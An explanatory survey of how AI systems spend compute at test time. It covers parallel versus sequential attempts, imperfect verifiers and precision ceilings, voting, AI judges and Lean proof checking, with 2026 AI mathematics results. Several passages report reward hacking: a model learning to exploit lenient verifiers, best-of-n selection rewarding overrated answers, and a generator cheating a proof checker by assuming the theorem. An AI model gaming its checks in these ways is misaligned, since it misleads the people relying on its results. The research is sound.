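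On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several runs. Three of the newest did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one. Six models provide only weak evidence of a trend, but the pattern would make sense if newer models are better at using a long run.

Long runs often stop being useful before they run out of tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues didn't tell the models whether their answers were right, more than 90% of runs on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. Telling the model whether each answer was correct helped on two benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised the success rate by 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback made no significant difference on the other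 three benchmarks. A long run that learns from failure may therefore need a reliable checker throughout the search, not just at the end.

To investigate why models get stuck, Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared independent attempts with sequential ones, in which the model saw its previous work before trying again. For the same number of solutions, independent attempts did better in mathematics and programming, even when an ideal selector chose the best solution from each set. Models that saw their earlier answers thought less and produced more similar solutions. In one sequence, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same failing program three times, although it received the error message each time. Longer prompts didn't cause the gap, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code didn't reduce accuracy.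 The comparison somewhat favors independent attempts, because they used more thinking tokens per solution.

Many tasks have a score instead of a right answer, such as making a program run faster. If the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts scores on average about

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

when N is large. This grows very slowly. The exact figures are about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested this on 12 long tasks with a model called Qwen3.8-27B. Twenty independent agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved.

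Wang and colleagues also tried giving each agent more time. On a machine learning task, doubling the session from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Justifying the extra time would have taken a gain of about 3.4 points, so running twice as many 6-hour agents was better. Similarly, *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) cites a study of coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens, where long sessions improved faster than independent sampling at first but later fell behind it.

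With enough chips, ten short runs can also finish in about a tenth of the time it takes to do one long run with the same total compute. But extra chips can't speed up a task that needs a long chain of steps.

### When generation is the limit

Generation is the limit when the search is unlikely to produce even one correct candidate, which happens when Np is well below one. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, the Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem, perhaps because their training included less code. In theory, a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write a correct program. But if p is one in a billion, it takes about 3 billion attempts to reach 95% coverage.

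It is hard to know when to give up. If p is one in 10,000, 10,000 attempts still have a 37% chance of all failing. After 10,000 failures, you can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3 in 10,000, so another 10,000 attempts might succeed or might be hopeless.

A stronger model can be a better use of compute than more attempts. When p is small, making it ten times larger raises coverage about as much as making ten times as many attempts. Brown and colleagues found that models from one family had similar coverage curves, but the stronger ones needed fewer attempts to reach the same coverage. Which model had higher coverage for the same compute depended on the task. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat a 70-billion-parameter one on two sets of mathematics word problems and a set of formal proofs, but the larger model was almost always better on competitive programming.

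Generation is also the bottleneck when a fast checker is almost always right, as with formal proofs. Any increase in coverage then raises the number of problems solved.

When each step of a task depends on the one before, independent copies of a model can repeat the early steps without getting much further. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, agents had to write a long piece of mathematics in a form that a computer can check. The best of 100 independent agents scored 19 out of 100. When 100 agents worked in ten teams whose members shared notes and could build on each other's progress, the best team scored 54.8.

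## Choosing the right answer with an imperfect verifier

A parallel search that has produced a correct answer must still identify it among the other candidates. Suppose the verifier accepts or rejects each candidate, and the search submits one of the accepted candidates at random. The chance that the submitted answer is correct depends on three rates: the probability p that a candidate is correct, the probability τ that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and the false acceptance rate f, the probability that it accepts a wrong one.

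### The precision ceiling

An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability

a = τp

The verifier accepts an attempt, right or wrong, with probability

s = τp + f(1 − p)

It rejects all N independent attempts with probability (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Each accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives the probability of submitting a correct answer, which Iyengar derives as

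S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The formula is the same if the search stops at the first accepted candidate. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the probability of success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. More attempts can't raise this ceiling, because every accepted candidate is equally likely to be wrong.

Suppose 1% of attempts are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones. The table gives the chance of success for different false acceptance rates.

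| False acceptance rate (f) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 1% | 8% | 41% | 48% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 57% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 59% | 99% | 99% |
| Coverage, for comparison | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% | 100% |

A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong candidates does almost as well as one that accepts 0.01% when there are ten attempts, but with 1,000 attempts it picks a wrong answer more than half the time. A verifier that does well in a small trial may therefore not be accurate enough for a large search.

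More attempts also make selection harder. At f = 1%, the chance of picking a correct candidate, given that one exists, falls from 90% with one attempt to 64% with 100 and 48% with 1,000. Coverage rises faster than this chance falls, so success still grows, but only up to the ceiling.

For a ceiling of 90%, f can be at most about a ninth of τp. If 1% of attempts are correct, the verifier can accept at most about one in 1,000 wrong candidates. If one attempt in 10,000 is correct, it can accept at most about one in 100,000. The hard problems that call for thousands of attempts therefore also need better verifiers.

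Rejecting correct candidates does less damage in a large search. If a stricter verifier halves τ but cuts f to a tenth, the 48% ceiling rises to 82%, and the search can make up for the lost candidates with about twice as many attempts. In a small search, a stricter verifier can make results worse. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that filtering a single patch through an AI verifier lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. The best policy was to use no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

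The same asymmetry appears when a verifier supplies a model's training signal. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a small model learned to exploit verifiers that leaned towards accepting, while verifiers that leaned towards rejecting only weakened the signal. The experiments covered one family of tasks and models of at most 4 billion parameters.

### Unit tests that miss bugs

The idea of a ceiling comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write short Python functions and keep trying until one passed a set of unit tests. They then ran the accepted functions on a much longer set of hidden tests. In one task, the function had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but the original tests contained no decimals, so it passed them.

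Accepted code from weaker models was wrong more often than accepted code from stronger ones. For many of the weaker models, the share of accepted code that was correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them match it. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

Iyengar's reanalysis of the same data, which covers 17 models, is compatible with this, although the tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs and only 1.5% of those by the weak model Vicuna-7B. A strong model's mistakes are apparently subtler, but it also makes far fewer of them, so its accepted code can still be more reliable. For example, suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its errors, about 97% of its accepted programs are correct. If a weak model is right 10% of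 the time and the tests pass 1.5% of its errors, the figure is about 88%.

A false acceptance rate measured with one generator may understate the rate for a better one. Resetting the pass mark can solve this problem for verifiers that give scores, but not for pass/fail test suites, which have no mark to reset. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the mark so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed.

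So far a wrong submission has counted the same as no submission. In practice, a hidden bug can cost more than a working program is worth. If a correct submission is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c, submitting pays only if

a/s > c/(1 + c)

When a bug does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, at least 80% of accepted programs have to be correct to break even. At that ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of four Llama and Code Llama models, even without counting the compute they used. Easy tasks pass within the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. When the harm from a bug was set high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

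These results come from short functions and older models, and the best number of attempts varied widely between models when the penalty for a bug was low. But the ceiling exists for any task where the verifier sometimes accepts wrong candidates.

### Majority voting

Without any verifier, a search can submit the answer that its attempts give most often. This can work even when most attempts are wrong. If 30% of attempts give the correct answer and the others are spread across dozens of wrong ones, the correct answer is still the most common.

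Voting fails when many attempts make the same mistake. Suppose 40% of attempts give the correct answer and 60% give the same wrong one. A single attempt is right 40% of the time, a vote among nine 27%, and a vote among 101 about 2%. Bay and Yearick prove that with enough attempts, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to each problem. The vote's success rate across a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems for which the most common answer is correct.

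That is why voting left Llama-3-8B-Instruct near 43% on the 128 competition mathematics problems while coverage reached 98%. Bay and Yearick measured a similar gap for a much smaller Llama model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the model reached 88% coverage, but voting accuracy stopped improving at 45% after about 64 attempts. On a typical problem, the 256 attempts amounted to only about 13 different answers.

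The gap between voting and coverage is smaller where the model is usually right. On grade-school word problems, voting reached 87% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 97% for the 70-billion-parameter version, against coverage of about 100% for both. Voting also needs correct answers to match exactly, as numbers do, but two correct programs or proofs rarely have the same text.

Voting helps least on hard problems, because few of the sampled answers are correct. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model 16 attempts at each of 441 geometry problems, most of which a specialized solver had failed to solve. A single attempt was right 24.2% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right on 68.9% of problems, but the majority vote was right on only 33.6%.

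Yue and Qu also trained a verifier to estimate the probability that each solution was correct. Submitting the top-scored solution succeeded on 36.5% of problems. A weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer, succeeded on 38.0%. Success depended heavily on how many of the 16 attempts were correct.

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Top-scored solution succeeds | Weighted vote succeeds |
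|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| 3 or more | 67.7% | 75.6% |

When only one attempt was correct, choosing the highest-scoring attempt picked it one time in seven, compared with 6.25% of the time for a random pick. The weighted vote did worse than a random pick, because several copies of a wrong answer can outweigh one correct answer. Doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage by 8.6 points and the weighted vote's success rate by 0.1 points.

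A correct answer can also come from bad reasoning. An AI critic examined one solution with the correct answer for each of 195 problems and judged that only 12 of the derivations followed from the premises. The critic may have been too strict, since about 12% of its objections concerned facts that the problem's text didn't fully specify. However, human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked. In research, people usually need the derivation too, so matching answers would be weak evidence that they could build on the result.

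### When the highest score picks the wrong answer

Many verifiers give scores instead of verdicts, and best-of-n submits the candidate with the highest score. Iyengar shows that the ceiling is then the share of correct candidates among those at the very top of the scoring range. This share can be higher or lower than the share among all candidates that would pass a threshold.

The highest score usually overstates a candidate's quality. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item and overpays. Likewise, a candidate can come first because it is good or because the verifier overrated it, and a larger pool contains more overrated candidates.

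Overrating candidates doesn't by itself make extra attempts harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that overrates every candidate by the same amount and so still ranks them perfectly. Random errors often just slow progress. If scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, the average quality of the top-scored candidate still rises with every extra candidate. With 1,000 candidates, it is 1.6 standard deviations above that of a typical one, compared with 3.2 for a perfect score.

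Extra attempts do harm when wrong candidates dominate the extreme scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct candidate and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of correct candidates follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong candidates one with μ_w and σ_w. If correct candidates score higher on average but the scores of wrong ones vary more, success first rises with n and then falls towards zero. The wrong side catches up at roughly

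n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

For example, an AI judge might give most wrong proofs low marks but give a few polished ones very high marks. Suppose correct candidates score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong candidates have a standard deviation of 1.5, their top score catches up with the top correct score at about 7 candidates. With a standard deviation of 1.25, this takes about 3,000. The formula is only a rough guide, partly because it ignores how rare correct candidates are. On hard problems, where wrong candidates greatly outnumber correct ones, they would catch up with fewer candidates.

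This also explains why a small trial can mislead. Whether a second candidate helps depends on how often a correct candidate outscores a wrong one. With thousands of candidates, the outcome depends on the rare ones with extreme scores, which a trial with a few candidates seldom includes.

Researchers first measured the decline with reward models that predict which responses people prefer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes the now-familiar curve that Gao and colleagues reported in 2023. As optimization against the reward model continued, its score kept rising, but true quality improved at first and then got worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between score and quality grew predictably with the strength of optimization.

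Khalaf and colleagues later proved that, under certain conditions, the average true quality from best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall "inevitable", but their theorem also allows steady improvement. A single turning point makes the best n easy to find if you have a set of candidates whose true quality you know.

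Another recommendation is to rely less on the top score. Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If λ is zero, every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions. A moderate λ gave better results than always taking the top score, but no single value was best for both safety and task completion under every kind of error.

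Yano and colleagues propose stopping early instead. Their method needs only the scores, not an answer key. It splits the scores into a high group and a low group, assumes the answers in the high group are correct, and estimates n* from the two groups. It fails if wrong answers score higher on average than correct ones. Another option is to generate candidates until one passes a threshold. *ROC-n-reroll* reports that this beats best-of-n for the same compute in tests with Qwen and Llama models on two sets of math problems.

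These methods limit the damage from a misleading score, but identifying correct answers that the verifier ranks below wrong ones requires more information.

### Asking several AI judges

Asking several judges can provide more information than asking one, but many judges accept the same wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent, a majority would seldom accept a wrong answer. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight AI judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six judges.

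Taking the majority vote of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of using one call, raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The success rate changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points.

The precision ceiling depends on the ratio f/τ, so extra judge calls lower it whenever they increase f by a larger factor than τ. Suppose a single call has a 75% chance of accepting each answer in one group, which makes up 60% of the wrong answers, and a 5% chance of accepting each of the other wrong answers. One call then accepts 47% of wrong answers. With many calls, the majority accepts all of the first group and none of the second, so f rises to 60%. If τ stays at 90% and 40% of attempts are correct, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

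The same approach helped on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, where nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 1.2 points with 4 attempts and 4.8 points with 64. Adding judges can therefore help on one kind of problem and be useless on another. Using different models doesn't fully eliminate shared errors either. Bay and Yearick cite a study in which nine judge models were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

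Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) are more optimistic about extra checking. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, they had a model check its own answers and found that its performance kept improving as they scaled up the search, enough to lift Gemini 1.5 Pro past o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues explain when repetition works. Suppose a judge compares a good candidate with a bad one and prefers the good one with probability 1/2 + σ. If repeated comparisons err independently, the majority of r comparisons is wrong with probability at most

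e^(−2rσ²)

A judge that is right 60% of the time needs at most about 230 comparisons to be right 99% of the time. This works only if the judge is more likely than not to pick the right answer for the particular pair being compared. If it tends to prefer a particular wrong answer, repeating the comparison makes it more likely to choose that answer.

Giving a judge better evidence can help more than adding votes. Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a set of patches for SWE-bench tasks fixed and gave the judge more information about the software project. The judge's advantage over chance, σ, rose from 0.04 to 0.09, and the share it achieved of the possible gain from perfect selection rose from 24% to 40%.

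### Combining weak verifiers

A search that uses several verifiers can give more weight to the better ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 reward models and AI judges. Finding good weights normally takes a lot of labeled answers, but Weaver uses the correct answers for only about 1% of the questions. It discards low-quality verifiers, estimates the accuracy of the rest mostly from how often they agree with each other, and weights them by that estimate.

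In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B made 100 attempts per question.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Majority vote | Weaver | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| MMLU College (college exams) | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| MMLU Pro (harder exams) | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
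| Average | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% |

On average, Weaver closed nearly four fifths of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection. The weights mattered, because an unweighted average of ten leading reward models scored 69.1%, less than the majority vote. The largest remaining gap was 8.9 points, on GPQA Diamond.

Running dozens of large verifiers on every candidate takes a lot of compute. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut verification compute by up to 99.97%. This would make it practical to check every candidate in a search, but the small model has to be trained for each kind of task, and it inherits any mistakes that the large verifiers share.

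Such shared mistakes are Weaver's main weakness. Its method for estimating accuracy assumes that verifiers err independently once you know whether the answer is correct. If many of them accept the same wrong answers, their agreement makes them look more reliable than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples. Weaver also had trouble with AIMO 2024, an especially difficult set of mathematics problems, because so few of the candidates were correct.

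Iyengar's tests with Weaver's published scores also gave mixed results. On MATH-500, the top-scored answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% with the AI judges. On a larger set of GPQA questions, answered by an older Llama model, the top-scored answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a randomly chosen judge. A combination that works well on one benchmark may therefore need retesting before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

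### Checking each step

A verifier can also check a solution while the model is writing it, which in principle saves a lot of work. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half of the time. A search that checks only finished solutions needs about a million attempts (2^20) to produce a correct one. If a perfect verifier checks every step and the model redoes the wrong ones, the model writes about 40 steps in total.

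But small errors add up over many steps. If the verifier wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps and the search abandons the solution each time, a correct 100-step solution has only a 37% chance of surviving. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that estimate how promising a partial solution is. It constructs a case in which an error of size ε in these estimates distorts the final output by an amount that grows like ε√H, where H is the number of steps and a step can be as short as a single token. In that case, a 1% error becomes serious at around 10,000 steps.

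Tests on mathematics problems show a similar weakness. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* compared step-by-step search with repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models. Step-by-step search did better with few samples, but its lead shrank as the number grew, and it eventually did worse. The verifiers ranked some good partial solutions too low, and the search sometimes discarded every path that led to a correct answer.

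Backtracking can help by letting the search return to an earlier point and try another path. Rohatgi and colleagues designed a method that moves randomly through a tree of partial solutions and sometimes deletes the latest step. They prove that, for a broad class of verifier errors, this prevents the damage from these errors from growing with the length of the solution. The method also beat simpler ones in experiments, but on tasks such as balancing brackets and writing test cases for Python programs. It may not work as well on long research problems, where a verifier might not detect a wrong turn until much later.

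### Splitting compute between generating and checking

Every judge call uses compute that could have gone to another attempt. SPLIT, Iyengar's method for dividing the budget, starts with a pilot on problems whose answers are known, typically with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. The pilot measures how hard the problems are, how often the verifier errs, and how much the generators' and judges' mistakes overlap. SPLIT then uses the success formula to predict each possible plan's result and chooses the plan with the best prediction.

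On new problems, SPLIT fell 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points short of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar tested lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. The table shows how many points each policy lost when the choice was between more attempts and more calls to AI judges.

| Policy | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| One judge call per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
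| Nine judge calls per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |

On MATH-500, where the judges share their mistakes, nearly all of the budget should go to generating candidates, but on GPQA some extra checking helps. Making nine judge calls per candidate was never the best choice. Ignoring shared mistakes when planning made losses 1.2 to 4.8 times larger.

The choice of generator also matters. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on the 128 mathematics problems, because the smallest budgets were too small for even one attempt by it. Three attempts by a model with about a ninth as many parameters solved 36% of the problems.

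The success formula also shows when to stop. If the search picks at random among accepted candidates, more attempts at a problem are useless once the verifier has accepted one. In simulations based on programming problems, stopping there saved 5% to 25% of the budget with almost no change in success. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised success by about half a percentage point.

SPLIT chooses the best plan for the verifiers it has, so it can't exceed their ceiling. It also needs a pilot that resembles the real task. When Iyengar used only the oldest systems in a small pilot for SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts for newer systems were far too low. For an open research problem, nobody has the answers a pilot requires, so a team would have to measure its verifier on solved problems and hope that the error rates are similar. The error rates on the open problem may well be worse,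 since the false acceptance rate of a fixed test can rise as generators improve. The correct share p is also usually lower on an open problem than on a solved one.

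## Mathematics with machine-checked proofs

A proof checker is a program that confirms every step of a proof written in a formal language. It makes almost no mistakes, so mathematicians don't have to hope that a verifier tested on solved problems will also work on open ones. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls Lean the most popular such language among mathematicians. Its use shows what happens to a parallel search when checking is reliable and takes few resources.

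### How a proof checker works

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". A computer can easily check such a list, but Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who has tried to publish one. Ordinary proofs skip steps that an expert reader can fill in.

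Lean makes complete proofs more practical to write. You start with a formal statement, such as "for every natural number n, if n is odd, then n × n is odd". Every word in it needs a formal definition. For example, "n is odd" means that n = 2k + 1 for some natural number k.

In Lean, a proof that the square of an odd number is odd is an object called a proof term, in this case a function. Given a number n and a k for which n = 2k + 1, the function returns the number 2k² + 2k, along with evidence that n × n is one more than twice that number. Lean treats the statement as a type, which describes what would count as a proof, and checks whether the term fits. If the function returned 3k² + 2k instead, the evidence wouldn't fit and Lean would reject the proof. An ordinary programming language does something similar when it rejects a program that tries to multiply a number by a word.

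In Lean, a small program called the kernel performs this test. People and AI systems usually write short commands, such as "simplify this equation", which other software expands into a proof term. That software can be long and full of bugs without making the proofs unreliable, because the kernel rejects any faulty term it produces. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), adds in *Lean* that anyone can export a proof and check it independently, so users don't have to trust a single kernel.

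A generator could still cheat by assuming the theorem as an extra axiom or leaving a gap in the proof, but this is easy to catch because Lean can list every axiom and gap that a theorem depends on. A bug in the kernel is harder to catch. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, which could cause Lean to accept a false theorem. Checking proofs with a second, separately written kernel reduces this risk.

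### Why large searches pay off

When the false acceptance rate is near zero, the precision ceiling is close to 100%, so a search succeeds about as often as it produces a complete formal proof. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 produces such a proof. With Lean as the verifier, a search of 300,000 attempts has a 95% chance of success. With an AI judge that accepts one wrong proof in 1,000, about a hundred wrong proofs would pass for every correct one, so a proof chosen at random from those accepted would be correct about 1% of the time.

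The drawback of Lean is that it rejects any proof that leaves something out, even if the proof is correct. Filling in every step was slow work until AI systems became able to do it.

Lean can also check a lemma (an intermediate result) before the rest of the proof exists. A search can keep the lemmas that pass and use its remaining attempts on the others. But Lean doesn't check whether a lemma is useful, so a search may still collect thousands of true lemmas that don't help prove the theorem.

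Checked lemmas are also safe to reuse. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics: nobody can personally verify every result they need, so researchers rely on authors they know and journals they trust. A formal proof lets them rely on work by a stranger or an AI agent.

### From olympiad problems to open problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which made this approach famous, learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements and training on the proofs that Lean accepted. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

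A year later, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools. People no longer had to translate the problems, but they had to grade the proofs. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

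Grading is much harder for research problems. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten problems from experts in various fields. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company concluded from experts' feedback that at least five of its attempts were probably right. It had been confident about another attempt that turned out to be wrong.

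Systems that write formal proofs were improving at the same time. Lean's project timeline records that one such system, AxiomProver, solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. By September 2026, OpenAI had posted a formal proof of its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, alongside a human-readable version. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about (2026)* calls the formal proof the overlooked part of the news, because writing such proofs had been "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently.

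*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to December 2026, AI systems and people using them resolved 32 of the top 100, more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025.

### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven and fully solved roughly one in seventeen.

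The search covered many problems but put little effort into most of them. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which rules out thousands of agents working on each problem. The release therefore provides good evidence about spreading attempts over many problems, but little about how many of the other 3,600 would have been solved with a hundred attempts each.

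It also doesn't show why the model failed on those problems. The model may have produced no proof, or one that didn't pass checking. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

Xena reports that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which included Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected a formal version of that argument. Another 14 papers needed repairs in the first few days, which Leech and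 colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

The withdrawn papers also illustrate a risk of building on results quickly, and other manuscripts in the release depend on each other too. A 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, narrows the region where the function's unexplained zeros can lie. Four other papers in the release cite it. Another paper proves that no algorithm can always decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions, and its proof relies on two other new results. When a model builds on its own results within days, an error can spread through several papers before any outsider has read the first one. A formal proof of the first result prevents most such errors from spreading.

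Publishing everything at once gave every mathematician the results on the same day, but few people can read hundreds of research papers. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

### What solving and formalizing cost

Binder estimated how much computation AI systems used to solve problems and to write solutions in Lean. The table converts the lowest and highest estimates to dollars, using the same price per operation as for the averages.

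| Task | Problems with data | Mean cost | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving | 9 | $110 | $7 | $330 |
| Writing the proof in Lean | 49 | $940 | $10 | $8,200 |
| Solving Navier–Stokes | 1 | $2.7 million | – | – |

Formalizing appears to cost about nine times as much as solving, but the two averages come from different sets of problems. The ratio also excludes Navier–Stokes as an outlier. Including it raises the mean cost of solving from $110 to about $270,000, nearly 300 times the mean cost of formalizing. A few famous problems can account for almost all of the spending, even though a typical problem may be cheap to solve.

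The $110 also covers only successful solutions. If failures cost as much as successes and one problem in eleven yields a result, as in the October release, the search costs about $1,200 per result. Formalization, which only successes need, costs slightly less.

Binder calls the estimates "highly uncertain" because AI companies publish little, and inconsistently, about the computation they use. But other rough figures are similar. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which announced ten results in August 2026, puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at about $2,000, or $200 per solution. Leech and colleagues guess $100 to $1,000 for each October result.

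Even a large error would leave AI far cheaper than people at this kind of problem. Binder assumes that a mathematician would need at least 0.37 years of full-time work per problem, and some famous problems took much longer. At $100 an hour, the $940 cost of an average formal proof would pay for only about nine hours of a specialist's time. When solving and formalizing cost this little, the cost of having an expert read the result starts to matter.

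Rechecking a finished proof is usually quick, but it can require powerful hardware. In 2026, Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Xena, an outside mathematician ran out of memory when trying to check it, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent them a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### What Lean doesn't check

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, divide the verification of a mathematical result into three layers.

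| Layer | Question | Who or what checks it | Cost per result as results multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid derivation | Does every step follow? | A proof checker | Falls towards zero |
| Statement fidelity | Does the formal statement mean what the original question asked? | An expert who also reads the formal language | Stays about the same |
| Significance | Is the result new, and does it matter? | The research community | Rises |

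A small error can make a formal statement differ from the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive integers. Xena gives a two-line Lean version which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this definition, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake would waste effort but mislead nobody, since a false statement has no proof. Mistakes are dangerous when they leave a statement that is true but easier to prove than the intended one. Kallel and El Louadi take an example from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. One version of a bound allows a different constant for each packing, while the intended version needs a single constant for all packings. The two differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant".

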